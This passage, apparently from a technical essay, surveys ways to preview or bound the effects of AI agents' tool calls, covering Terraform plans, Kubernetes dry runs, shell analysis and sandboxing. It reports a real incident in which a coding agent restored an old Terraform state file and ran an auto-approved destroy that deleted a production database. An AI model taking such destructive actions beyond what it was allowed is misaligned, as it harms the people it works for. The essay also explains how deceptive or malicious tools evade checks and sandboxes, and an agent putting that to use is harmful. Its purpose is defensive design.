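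A bigger limitation is that Terraform compares the plan with what the provider reports and cannot check the cloud service independently. HashiCorp even tells providers to report a value in the user's original form when the service returns an equivalent value in another form. A provider that changed a database as planned but also sent the database's name to a metrics server would pass every check, because the message would not appear in the database's settings. The contract only tests whether a provider's reports are consistent with each other, so it catches many honest mistakes but very little deception.

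### Previews in AWS and Kubernetes

AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, CloudFormation, offers a similar preview. A user submits an edited template for a *stack*, a group of resources that CloudFormation manages together. CloudFormation compares the template with the stack and produces a *change set*, which lists the resources it would add, modify or delete, with their settings before and after. According to AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*, the stack does not change until the user executes the change set.

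Like Terraform plans, CloudFormation change sets sometimes contain unknowns. When an update might replace a resource, CloudFormation can't determine in advance whether another resource's reference to it will change. It lists the change anyway and labels it "Dynamic", as AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* explains. The label means the change itself may not happen, whereas Terraform's placeholder marks only an unknown value. Listing possible changes keeps the bound sound but makes it less precise, because some of them may not occur.

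AWS also has two safeguards outside the preview. According to AWS's *CreateChangeSet*, a caller who submits a template that could alter permissions in the account must explicitly acknowledge this. The acknowledgement is a parameter in the request, so it protects against an agent only if the agent can't set it. The second safeguard is a stack policy, which can forbid updates to chosen resources. AWS's *ExecuteChangeSet* states that CloudFormation enforces this policy during the update, so it applies even if the reviewer misses something.

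Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines, takes another approach. Clients ask its central server to create, change or delete objects, each of which describes something the system should run or store. If a client marks a request as a *dry run*, the server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object and validates the result, as it would for a real request, but then returns the object without saving it. The developers built this partly because, according to Kubernetes (2019), merging a change can have surprising results, such as a list in an unexpected order.

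Terraform's providers contain separate functions for planning a change and for making it, so the plan can differ from the change that is made. Kubernetes avoids most of that risk because its dry run uses the same code as the real request, but running that code can cause side effects even in a dry run. Before saving an object, the server may send it to *admission webhooks*, which are outside services that an organisation adds to inspect or alter requests. If a webhook reserved a network address for each new application, a dry run would reserve one too.

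Kubernetes requires an admission webhook to declare how it handles side effects before it can be called in a dry run. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives two values of the webhook's `sideEffects` field that permit this. `None` means that calling the webhook never has side effects. `NoneOnDryRun` means that the webhook may have side effects but suppresses them when the request is marked as a dry run. If a dry run would reach a webhook with neither value, the server fails the whole request without calling the webhook.

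So when a declaration is missing, the user loses only a preview, which is the right way to fail. A false declaration can break the guarantee in Kubernetes' *API Overview* that dry runs have no side effects, because the server can't see a webhook's code and has to rely on whoever wrote the declaration. Here an ordinary infrastructure tool depends on an opaque tool's description of itself.

Three other features of the dry run matter for agents:

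- The server makes up some values, such as random names, identifiers and network addresses, and will probably choose different ones for the real request. Terraform would mark these as unknown. A dry run returns specific values that look like predictions, so a policy that compares the preview with the result has to ignore those fields.
- Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request. An agent that can preview a deletion can therefore also perform it, unless some other component stands in between.
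- Most requests concern a single object. If an agent previews two related objects, the server checks the second without the first, because it never saved the first.

### What a plan leaves out

Terraform's developers deliberately left a gap in its plans. A configuration can attach a *provisioner* to a resource to run a script when Terraform creates or destroys that resource. The script may run on the new server or on the machine running Terraform. HashiCorp explains that Terraform can't include these scripts' actions in a plan "because they can in principle take any action". If the agent in the shop example had added a new server with a script that uploads the customer list, the plan would have listed the new server but not the upload.

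The script's text appears in the machine-readable plan, but under the configuration rather than the changes. A policy can find it there and refuse every plan that contains a provisioner. That's a sensible rule for agents, since HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* recommends exhausting all the alternatives first. But if the organisation needs the script, someone has to read it. If the script fails, Terraform marks the new resource as *tainted*, because the script may have left it half configured, and the next plan deletes and recreates it.

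Provider errors and service limits can stop a plan partway through. In the shop example, Terraform would delete the old database and then ask AWS for a new one. If the account had reached its limit on databases of that kind, AWS would refuse the request, and Terraform would not roll back the deletion. The plan would still be correct as a bound, because it listed the deletion, but it would be badly wrong as a prediction, because it described a shop with a database. AWS now checks for exceeded limits and conflicting names when it creates a change set, but it warns that an update can still fail because of conditions that arise only while the update runs.

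Plans also cover only the resources that the tool manages. Terraform doesn't search the account for other objects, so a server that somebody created by hand won't appear in a plan even if it depends on the database. And a plan shows each resource's new settings, but not how the change will affect people or other systems. The shop's plan marks the web server as "updated in-place", but AWS has to stop the server to move it to a larger machine, so the website goes offline for a while. Deleting an object in Kubernetes can likewise prompt separate programs to clean up related data, in any order, and a dry run doesn't include their work.

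Producing a plan can also have side effects. Terraform runs the provider's code with access to the account, so a malicious provider could act before there is a plan to review. According to HashiCorp, a saved plan file also contains passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, even those Terraform hides on the screen. An agent that reads the raw file to check its own work may send those values to the company that runs the model.

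### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026 an AI agent used Terraform to delete DataTalks.Club's online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed account. He teaches Terraform in his courses (Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*), so he knew what the commands could do.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes moving another website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two apart. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

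| Step | State file | What the plan contained | Who checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent runs `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` | Missing | A long list of resources to create | Grigorev, who cancelled after Terraform had created some of them |
| The agent deletes duplicates with AWS's command-line tool | Not used | There was no plan | Nobody, beyond the agent's own analysis |
| The agent runs `terraform destroy` | An older file describing the course platform | Deletion of everything in that file | Nobody |

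In the first step, Terraform followed HashiCorp's specification and planned to create every resource that the configuration described but the state file didn't list. The refresh couldn't correct the mistake, because it only looks up objects that the state file lists. So Terraform computed the plan correctly, but from a state file that didn't match the account. The plan was still useful because its length made Grigorev suspicious, and when he asked the agent about it, he learned that Terraform was treating everything as not yet created.

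While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the older one, but Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove what Terraform had created. This seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

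Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. The temporary state file on that laptop listed only what Terraform had just created, so `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates and left the platform alone. The command deleted the platform because the agent had restored the missing older state file. That file accurately described the platform, but it was the wrong one for what Grigorev wanted to do.

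`terraform destroy` also computes a plan, and that plan would have listed the course database. The last step went wrong because the agent ran the command with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the plan. Grigorev draws the same conclusion and blames himself for delegating planning, applying and destroying.

A review would probably have saved the database, but this is less certain than it looks. Grigorev expected to see a list of deletions. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so Terraform would have used the same names for both, and only details such as AWS's identifiers and the length of the list would have shown the difference. The rule against deleting databases would have been more reliable than a tired person at eleven at night, but only if it ran somewhere the agent couldn't avoid it. This agent could turn off approval, and it could also delete things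 directly through AWS's command-line tool, where there was no plan to check.

The automated backups were deleted with the database, which Grigorev hadn't expected. They were part of the database, not separate resources in Terraform, so even a careful reader of the plan might have missed that they would be deleted. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows.

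Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every command himself. He moved the state file to shared storage, made backups that Terraform doesn't control, and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS setting blocks deletion of the database, whatever the plan contains, until someone turns the setting off.

### Which other tools could produce plans

Plans work well for infrastructure for three reasons. First, each resource has a fixed list of settings, so a program can compute exactly how the current settings differ from the desired ones. Second, a record links names to real objects. HashiCorp notes that Terraform is designed on the assumption that nothing else changes those objects. If something else changes them, a plan can be out of date by the time Terraform applies it. Third, provider developers have agreed to write a planning function and to keep to its results.

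Some of the tools that agents use come close to these conditions. A database has a declared structure of tables and columns, and changes to it, known as migrations, can go through a similar comparison and review. Prisma, which makes database software, advertises a new version for use with coding agents in which migrations verify every step and there is no command to reset the database. This is the company's own description, but the conditions for it to work are there. A calendar event also has fixed fields and a current state, so a calendar tool could show an event before and after a change. It would also have to list the invitations sent to guests.

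`write_file` could also have a planning function that reads the disk and returns the file's old and new contents, so the user would see what the call would overwrite. The plan would include the metrics message only if the developer chose to add it.

Other tools offer little for a plan to compare. An email has no earlier version, so a plan to send one just repeats the recipient and the text. Those are worth showing to a user, but the client application already has them from the model's request. Shell commands are even harder to plan. A command such as `python cleanup.py` has no list of settings, no record of what it manages and no provider that guarantees its effects. As with a provisioner's script, anyone who wants to know what it will change has to start from its text.

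## The case for analysing the command or the tool's code

A shell command is a small program, and the client application has its full text before running it. If software could compute from that text everything the command might change, nobody would have to rewrite a tool in a new language or wait for its developer to add a planning function. The result would also hold for every starting state, whereas a Terraform plan describes changes to one recorded state. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) argues that shell users should have such checks, as users of most other widely used languages do. Shell users now tend to discover a mistake when the script runs, and by then it may have deleted their files.

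The approach also works on a tool's own code, if the caller has it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposes it for the scripts that come with agent skills, and Adam and colleagues apply it to tool servers.

### Running a program on descriptions of values

Most of this work rests on abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented as a unified account of program analyses that had seemed unrelated. At any moment, a running program is in one *concrete state*, which includes the values of its variables and the contents of the disk. An analyser doesn't know which state will occur, and there are too many to try one by one, so it runs the program on *abstract states*, each of which describes a set of concrete states. For example, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* uses regular expressions to describe possible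 file paths, host-name patterns to describe network addresses and intervals to describe whole numbers.

Two maps connect the descriptions to the states:

- γ(A) is the set of all concrete states that the description A covers.
- α(S) is the most precise description that covers every state in the set S.

If an integer may be 2 or 5, the most precise interval is α({2, 5}) = [2, 5]. But γ([2, 5]) = {2, 3, 4, 5}, which includes 3 and 4, values that never occur. Abstract interpretation allows this imprecision so that the analysis finishes in finite time.

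For each concrete step f of the program, such as an assignment or a deletion, the analyser needs an abstract step f♯ that turns one description into another. The abstract step is sound if it never loses a possible outcome:

f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f♯(A)) for every description A.

Here f(S) means all the states that f can produce from states in S. If a second step g also has a sound abstract version, then

g(f(γ(A))) ⊆ g(γ(f♯(A))) ⊆ γ(g♯(f♯(A))).

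The first inclusion holds because f♯ is sound, and the second because g♯ is. So checking each kind of step once gives a sound bound for any sequence of them.

When an analyser can't determine which branch a program will take, it analyses both and combines the results with a *join*. The join A ⊔ B is the most precise description that covers everything in both A and B. For intervals, [2, 3] ⊔ [7, 8] = [2, 8]. The least precise description is *top*, written ⊤, which covers every state. An analyser can always fall back on ⊤ and remain sound, but this gives only the useless bound "anything may change".

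Analysing loops requires one more operation. Suppose a script creates files called `backup-0`, `backup-1` and so on, and the analyser can't determine how many times the loop will run. The description of the counter keeps growing, from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. *Widening*, written A ∇ B, also covers both A and B, but it deliberately includes more values than necessary so that the sequence must stop growing. For intervals, it can replace a rising upper limit with infinity, so that [0, 0] ∇ [0, 1] = [0, ∞). The analyser then reports that the script may create a backup file with any number, even if the loop always stops after three files.

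Some imprecision is unavoidable because program proofs are undecidable in general (Rice's theorem is the best-known result of this kind). Cousot's later overview, *Abstract Interpretation*, concludes from this that every automatic tool must, on some programs, run forever, miss real behaviour or raise false alarms. A tool that computes sound bounds and always finishes will therefore raise false alarms on some programs.

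### A bound for one dangerous command

An agent might empty a build folder with the command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`. The shell replaces `"$OUT"` with the value of the variable `OUT`, and `*` with the names of everything in that folder except hidden files. The program `rm` then deletes each item, including folders and their contents, without a confirmation prompt.

A simple set of descriptions is enough to bound it:

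- a single string, such as `/home/ana/shop/build` or the empty string;
- `p/**`, which means the folder `p` and everything under it;
- ⊤, which means any string.

Let D♯ be the abstract step that takes a description of `OUT` and returns the paths the command may delete. For now, we assume that the disk contains no symbolic links.

| Value of `OUT` | Description | D♯: paths that the command may delete |
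| --- | --- | --- |
| `/home/ana/shop/build` | that string | `/home/ana/shop/build/**` |
| Unset | the empty string | `/**` |
| Unknown | ⊤ | `/**` |

When the value is known, the bound is tight. It includes the `build` folder itself and any hidden files directly inside it, which the command would leave alone, but few users would mind.

If `OUT` is unset, the shell by default substitutes an empty string, so `rm` receives `/*` and tries to delete nearly everything on the machine. The bound `/**` is then close to accurate. If `OUT` is unknown, the bound is the same because `OUT` could name any folder, although a typical run would empty just one. A cautious policy has to refuse both commands, even though the second is probably routine.

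Writing `"${OUT:?}"` instead makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is unset or empty. That prevents the most likely disaster, but it doesn't improve the bound for an unknown value, because `OUT` might still be `/`.

Now suppose that the script sets `OUT` itself:

```
if [ "$1" = "release" ]; then
    OUT=/home/ana/shop/build/release
else
    OUT=/home/ana/shop/build/debug
fi
rm -rf "$OUT"/*
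```

The analyser doesn't know the script's first argument, `$1`, so it joins the two values:

`/home/ana/shop/build/release` ⊔ `/home/ana/shop/build/debug` = `/home/ana/shop/build/**`

D♯ then returns `/home/ana/shop/build/**`. This bound includes a third folder, `build/archive`, which neither branch can touch, so a rule that protects the archive would block a harmless script. The join loses precision because no single pattern in this set covers exactly two folders. An analyser could avoid this by following each branch separately to the end, but the number of paths can double with every branch. If one branch left `OUT` unset, the join of the empty string and a real path would be ⊤, and the bound would correctly grow to `/**`.

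If the script sets `OUT="/home/ana/shop/$NAME"` and `NAME` is unknown, the value of `OUT` is only partly known, and it is unsound for the analyser to approximate it as `/home/ana/shop/**`. `NAME` could be `../..`, in which case `OUT` would resolve to `/home` and the command would delete every user's files. The abstract step for joining strings therefore has to return ⊤ unless something earlier in the script rules out `..`.

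Reading the variable just before execution recovers most of the lost precision. If the client finds that `OUT` is `/home/ana/shop/build`, the bound shrinks from the whole disk to one folder. If `OUT` is a relative path such as `build`, the client also needs to know the current folder. *Analyzing Shell Scripts*, a tutorial at POPL 2026, teaches participants to build a checker for catastrophic `rm` commands that combines analysis of the text with information from the running system.

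This doesn't help with a value the script computes as it runs, as in `OUT=$(cat settings.txt)`. For cases the advance check can't settle, Lazarek and colleagues propose a monitor that stops the script when it is about to do something dangerous, though the earlier lines will have run by then.

### Why every command needs a specification

The example has a well-known real counterpart in the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store. The updater found its own folder by taking the path used to start it and removing everything after the last slash. If a user started it from inside that folder as plain `update.sh`, the path had no slash, so changing to the folder failed and the variable `STEAMROOT` was left empty. A later line ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` and deleted everything the user had permission to delete.

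Searching the text for suspicious patterns is a poor defence against such bugs. Lazarek and colleagues wrote two versions of a repair that differ by one character. The correct version uses `!=` to delete a folder only if it is not the root of the disk. The faulty version uses `=`, so it deletes the folder only if it is the root. ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, matches patterns in the text and can't tell the two versions apart.

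Even an analyser that understands the shell language needs a definition of what each command does, often for each combination of options. The shell interprets variables, branches and loops itself, but `rm` is a separate program, perhaps written in a different language and available only as a compiled file. An analyser can't learn from the script that `-r` makes `rm` delete folders. D♯ worked in the example only because its definition already included what `rm -rf` does.

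Shseer, which Narsipur developed and describes in *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context*, stores these definitions as pairs, each made up of a *precondition* on the file system and the change that follows if it holds. A path can be a file, a directory or absent.

| Command | Precondition | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `rm p` | `p` is a file | `p` becomes absent |
| `rm -r p` | `p` is a file or a directory | `p` becomes absent |
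| `mkdir p` | `p` is absent | `p` becomes an empty directory |
| `touch p` | `p` is absent | `p` becomes a file |
| `touch p` | `p` exists | none |
| `cp p q` | `p` is a file and `q` is a directory | a copy of `p` appears inside `q` |
| `cp p q` | `p` is a file and `q` is not a directory | `q` becomes a copy of `p` |

Shseer uses these pairs in *symbolic execution*, which is related to the method above. It gives each unknown value a symbol, steps through the script and collects the conditions that the symbols must meet. A constraint solver then checks whether any possible state meets them all. Suppose a script runs `rm -r "$1"` and then `cat "$1/config"`. After the first command, the path `$1` no longer exists, but the second command needs a file inside it. No state satisfies both conditions, so the second command will fail whatever `$1` is.

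The pairs also capture partial failures. If `foo` doesn't exist, `rm foo boo goo` reports failure but still deletes the other two files. Shseer models the command as three separate deletions, so it doesn't treat the error as proof that nothing changed.

But Shseer doesn't model what files contain. If `cp` replaces last year's accounts with an empty file, Shseer records only that a file exists before and after. Running `touch` on an existing file changes its modification time, but the table lists no change. These omissions make sense for a program that looks for deleted system folders, but they mean its output can't be used as a complete list of effects.

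Narsipur describes Shseer as "a bug finder and not a verification tool". It has definitions for six common utilities and, by default, treats any other command as changing nothing. Under another setting, it treats an unfamiliar command as one that could do anything, and discards all it has inferred about the file system. It also treats an unknown word such as `$1` as a file name, although a caller could pass `-r` there and change what `rm` does.

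SaSh, a later system from the same group, makes similar assumptions. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues ran it on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 of the bugs and gave no false warnings on the repaired scripts. It found the Steam bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds, although 83 branching points come before the deletion. It has also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes.

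The one bug SaSh missed was in a Debian script that, when asked only to print a list of packages, also deletes a folder the user named. SaSh doesn't warn about deleting a folder the user named, because scripts often do that on purpose. Whether the deletion was wrong depended on what the user had permitted, and that information isn't in the script's text.

SaSh achieves its low rate of false warnings by giving up soundness. It assumes that commands succeed unless the script itself handles failure, and it follows most loops for only three rounds instead of widening. Lazarek and colleagues argue that nearly any script is dangerous in some contrived environment, so a checker that warned of every possible danger would flag almost every script. This is a good argument for a tool that helps developers find mistakes, but a weaker one for a tool that approves an agent's commands, because SaSh gives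 commands it doesn't recognise an empty specification, so a script that only calls an unfamiliar program can pass without a warning.

### Caruca: specifications from trial runs

Experts wrote the definitions in Shseer and SaSh by hand, and there are far too many commands, options and versions to continue that way. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, automate the job for programs whose code nobody can read. With `rm` as the example, Caruca works in four steps:

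1. **Syntax from documentation.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads the manual page and writes a structured list of the command's options and arguments, with a type for each. For `rm` it records that `-r` and `-f` are options without values and that the remaining arguments are paths.
2. **Configurations.** An ordinary program combines the options and pairs each combination with different starting conditions. A path may lead to a file, an empty directory, a directory with one item, or nothing. An integer argument takes the values −1, 0 and 1. `rm` has 8,749,056 such configurations.
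3. **Traced runs.** Caruca runs each configuration in a sandbox that diverts changes away from the real disk. It records the program's file-related requests to the operating system and compares the disk before and after. When `path` is a file, the simplified record for `rm path` is "read path, delete path".
4. **Specification.** Fixed rules turn the records into preconditions and changes. One result is that `rm -r -f` on an existing file or directory leaves it absent and reports success.

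Caruca uses the language model only in the first step. It observes a command's effects directly, so a manual page that misdescribes them can't corrupt the result. However, Caruca would never test an option missing from the manual. The model's syntax lists completely matched the experts' lists for 116 of 120 commands.

Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands that had handwritten ones. It failed on `git` because its generator can't create the existing repository that `git` needs. In a few places, the handwritten specifications were wrong and Caruca's were right. Most of the comparison, though, concerned properties such as whether a command can run in parallel on pieces of its input. Only 18 of the handwritten specifications, all from Shseer, described changes to the file system, and Caruca matched all 18.

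By default, Caruca tries at most four options at a time. That limit seems safe, because only nine of about 665,000 commands in a collection of scripts from GitHub used more. Even with this limit, 24 of the 120 commands would take more than a day to process. Caruca also never varies environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the session that starts them.

Can a specification from trial runs support a sound bound? Let T be the set of arguments and states that Caruca tried, and M the set of changes it would predict. The trials show that

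W(t, a, s) ⊆ M for every pair (a, s) in T.

To be sound, a check must cover every state that may hold when the call executes, and no finite number of trials can do that. Cousot likewise classes debugging as unsound because it leaves out some executions.

Caruca has to assume that a command treats untried inputs like tried ones of the same type. It had run only 10% of the GitHub commands exactly as written. Its reported coverage of 97.78% depends on treating all paths of one kind as equivalent, along with most text arguments, whole numbers and lengths of argument list. Lamprou and colleagues point out that this assumption could fail. If `rm` wrote an extra file whenever it received five names, Caruca wouldn't detect it. They also note that text arguments aren't interchangeable for a command such as `xargs`, which runs whatever other command its arguments name.

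Benign software has such exceptions too. When its input is too large for memory, GNU `sort` writes temporary files to the folder set by the `TMPDIR` environment variable. Trials that use small inputs and don't change `TMPDIR` would miss both the files and their location.

Caruca would also miss the metrics message in `write_file`, because by default it records only requests that concern files. Its developers designed the recording to be extensible, so that gap is easy to close. A deceptive tool is harder to catch, since it could send its message only on a machine that doesn't look like a sandbox. A remote service can't be put in Caruca's sandbox, so testing an email service ten thousand times would send that many emails.

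For a long-established utility from a trusted source, the assumption is reasonable, and a mined specification is probably better than a hastily written one. A client could make the assumption safer by treating any call with untried options or unusual environment variables as ⊤. For a tool from an unknown developer, the trials can justify a refusal by showing what the tool can do, but they can't show that it does nothing else.

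### System calls in compiled programs

A compiled program can be analysed without running it, because its machine code can still be read. To open or delete a file or contact another computer, a program has to make a *system call*, a request to the operating system. Under Linux on x86-64 processors, it puts a number that identifies the request into a particular register, a small storage slot in the processor, and then executes the `syscall` instruction.

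*B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a program's code to list the system calls it may make. It first reconstructs a map of how control can pass between parts of the code. Where a jump depends on a value that B-Side can't determine, it includes every function whose address the reachable code loads, which makes the map too large rather than too small. It then finds each `syscall` instruction and works backwards to places where the code could have set the system call's number, using symbolic execution to follow the number through memory.

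Many programs make their system calls through a single shared function, called a *wrapper*, that takes the system call number as an argument. At the `syscall` instruction inside the wrapper, the number could be any that a caller supplies, so analysing only that instruction would make B-Side's list of system calls useless. B-Side therefore tries to recognise wrappers and examines each place that calls them.

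Thévenon and colleagues checked B-Side for missed calls by recording the calls that six popular server and database programs made while running their full test suites. B-Side's lists included every recorded call, while two earlier tools, Chestnut and SysFilter, missed some. B-Side's average F₁ score, which combines missed calls and unnecessary ones, was 0.81 out of 1. Because B-Side missed none, this score implies that roughly 30% of the calls it listed never occurred in the tests.

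Both figures depend on the tests. The programs may be able to make some of the apparently unnecessary calls even though the tests didn't trigger them, and both the tests and the lists may miss other calls that the programs can make. Thévenon and colleagues don't claim full soundness, because no method can recover the structure of every compiled program and because B-Side recognises wrappers by a rule of thumb.

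On programs from the Debian Linux distribution, B-Side listed an average of 43 system calls, compared with 95 for SysFilter and 271 for Chestnut, though each average covers only the programs that tool could handle. B-Side failed on 20.8% of the 557 programs, nearly always because it hadn't finished after three hours.

These lists are useful for their intended purpose of blocking system calls that a program never needs, so that an attacker who takes over the program can't use them. They can also expose a false description. If `write_file` were a compiled program, its list would include the calls for opening a network connection, which its description gives no reason to expect. About 68% of the Debian programs in one of the tests didn't need the call that creates a network socket, so its presence in a list is somewhat informative.

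But a list of system calls gives very little information about which data will change. B-Side determines each call's identifying number, but not the file name or address passed with it. A program that saves a test file and one that overwrites the user's shell configuration can have identical lists, since both open a file and write to it. In terms of the `rm` example, every path in the bound is ⊤. Splitting a program's run into phases with separate lists barely helps. For the web server Nginx, the phases that contain most of the code still allowed 79 to 83 of its 93 calls.

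Thévenon and colleagues' analysis doesn't produce a list of possible system calls for tools written in Python. They exclude interpreted languages because the compiled program is then the interpreter, and the script is just a file that it reads. A list for the Python interpreter would have to cover every system call that Python can make, so it would be the same for `cleanup.py` as for a script that prints the date.

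## The case for confining the tool instead of predicting it

An operating system can block a program from opening a file without any other information about the program. Supporters of confinement want clients to run agents' tools inside a sandbox, which limits a tool's effects whatever its description claims or its code does. This works even for a Python script that no analyser can handle, or a program whose developer lies about what it does.

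Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentBound* that tool servers badly need such limits. Many run as ordinary processes on the user's machine with all of the agent's permissions, and the Model Context Protocol leaves security to the application. Android, by contrast, requires each app to list the permissions it needs and enforces that list.

Let R be the set of changes that a sandbox permits, and let W_R(t, a, s) be the changes that tool t makes inside it. If the sandbox works correctly, then

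W_R(t, a, s) ⊆ R for every tool t, all arguments a and every state s.

So R is a sound bound for any tool, including one that nobody has examined. W_R can differ from W, because a tool whose action is blocked may stop, retry or do something else within R. Somebody still has to choose an R that is small enough to be safe and large enough for the tool to work.

### Enforcing a footprint on `write_file`

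A common kind of sandbox is a *container*, a group of processes with its own view of the machine. It starts without access to the user's files, and the sandboxing software then *mounts* chosen folders into it, each read-only or writable. The software can also remove network access, use firewall rules to allow or block particular addresses, or send all traffic through a proxy that checks each destination.

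System-call filters add a coarser limit. A Linux filter can refuse calls by number, and B-Side's lists are meant for such filters. It can't check which file a call would open, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for agent code in which a supervisor process intercepts file-related calls and redirects writes to a separate folder.

The description of `write_file` implies the footprint `file:{path}`. Suppose the user enforces it by mounting the project folder as writable and switching the network off:

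| What the code tries to do | Without a sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the metrics message | The message goes out | The attempt fails |
| Write `tests/test_a.py` | The file changes | The file changes, if the code gets that far |
| Write to the same path when it is a symbolic link to the user's shell configuration | The shell configuration changes | The real shell configuration stays the same |

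The code sends the message first, so if its developer didn't plan for a failed message, the tool stops there and the user gets an error. The error is annoying, but it also reveals that a tool for writing files tried to use the network.

This boundary is looser than the footprint, since the tool can overwrite anything in the project folder. A tool server usually starts once and then handles many calls, so its sandbox has to allow for all of them. (A fresh sandbox for each call, with limits computed from analysed code, could be tighter.)

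### AgentBound: permission manifests for tool servers

AgentBound limits each tool server to the permissions it declares. The server comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, chosen from a fixed vocabulary such as "read files" and "make outgoing network connections". When the server starts, the user makes each permission specific, for example by naming a folder or a web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that has only those permissions. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the launch. The user can therefore grant less than the manifest lists, but not more.

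Tool servers don't yet come with such manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, who judged 17 correct and four wrong. Four more were still under discussion, and the other 71 got no reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is weak evidence because it is based on only 21 manifests.

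As a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. That percentage overstates how well the generator works, because most servers need only a few of the permissions, so most of the answers are an easy "no". Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a permission that the researchers had included. Inside a sandbox, such an omission would break part of the tool, and someone would probably notice and fix it. In the other six, the generated manifest included a permission that the researchers had left out, which is harder to notice.

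Bühler and colleagues also ran malicious servers. One that they wrote themselves stole a private login key when it ran without a sandbox. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access limited as well, it couldn't read the key at all. A fake Google Maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address couldn't connect to that address. The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to start-up, depending on the server and the machine, and then less than a millisecond per operation on average.

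The protection has gaps. AgentBound installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so any scripts the package runs during installation aren't subject to them. It also translates permitted host names into numerical addresses, so permitting one website may also permit others at the same address. And it depends on the Docker container software and the Linux kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in either could escape.

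### Running the tool on a copy of the disk

A sandbox can also let a tool make any changes to a temporary copy, so that the user decides afterwards which to keep. An *overlay file system* makes this faster than copying the whole disk for each command, because it copies only what the command changes. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes `try`, a Linux utility that does this for any command. It uses OverlayFS, a part of Linux that layers an empty temporary folder over the real disk and presents the two as one disk.

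1. When the command reads a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one.
2. When the command changes a file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer and changes the copy.
3. When the command deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the real file.
4. When the command ends, `try` lists the differences in the upper layer. The user can apply all of them, some of them or none.

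Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a language model's script that is meant to clear its own folder but has nearly the same bug as the Steam updater. Under `try`, the script appears to succeed, but the real folders are still there. The user sees a list that begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`.

An overlay avoids the false alarms of code analysis because it records a real execution. When the value of `OUT` was unknown, the analyser's bound for `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` was the whole disk. Under `try`, the user would see the one folder that the command emptied. The result holds only for the state in which the command ran, but `try` applies the recorded changes instead of running the command again, so there is no need to predict what a second run would do. The list of changes can be very long, though. In an example on the software's page, binpash's *try*, installing the programming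 language Rust leaves 1.2 gigabytes of files in the upper layer.

*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) uses the same idea to show programmers what each line of a shell script does while they are still writing it. It stacks one overlay on another. Each command runs in the top overlay, and ShellVis then lists the command's changes, merges them into the overlay below and clears the top one for the next command. In the paper's example, a script should sort photos into folders by year, but the folders don't exist. The `mv` command therefore renames a photo to `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. The programmer sees the mistake at the line that caused it, and the original photos are safe.

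Neither system can take back a network request. If `write_file` runs under `try` with default settings, the new test file stays in the upper layer, but the metrics message goes out immediately and doesn't appear in the list of differences. The command can also read most of the user's files, so it could send a password over the network without leaving any differences. Users can hide chosen paths and switch the network off, but `try` is meant to protect against accidents. Lamprou and colleagues exclude programs that deliberately attempt to escape, and binpash warns against running commands that the user doesn't trust.

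Another problem is that an installer that has to download files can't get far with the network switched off. Horowitz and Heer explain that a sandbox can't simulate requests to arbitrary computers because nobody can anticipate their replies. They suggest pausing the script before each request so that the user can approve the request, stop the script or type in a likely reply, but they haven't tested this.

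Overlays can be fast. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system for agents that creates a separate workspace in under 350 microseconds and merges small changes back in under a millisecond. The photo script takes 0.5 seconds on its own and 3.5 seconds in ShellVis, but Horowitz and Heer attribute most of the delay to how their prototype reports results. The prototype has a worse problem on macOS, where a command that uses a file's full path reaches the real file.

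### Holding messages back: Cordon and Atomix

Software can't undo a sent email, but it can delay sending it. Two research systems from 2026 combine temporary copies of files with a queue for all other side effects.

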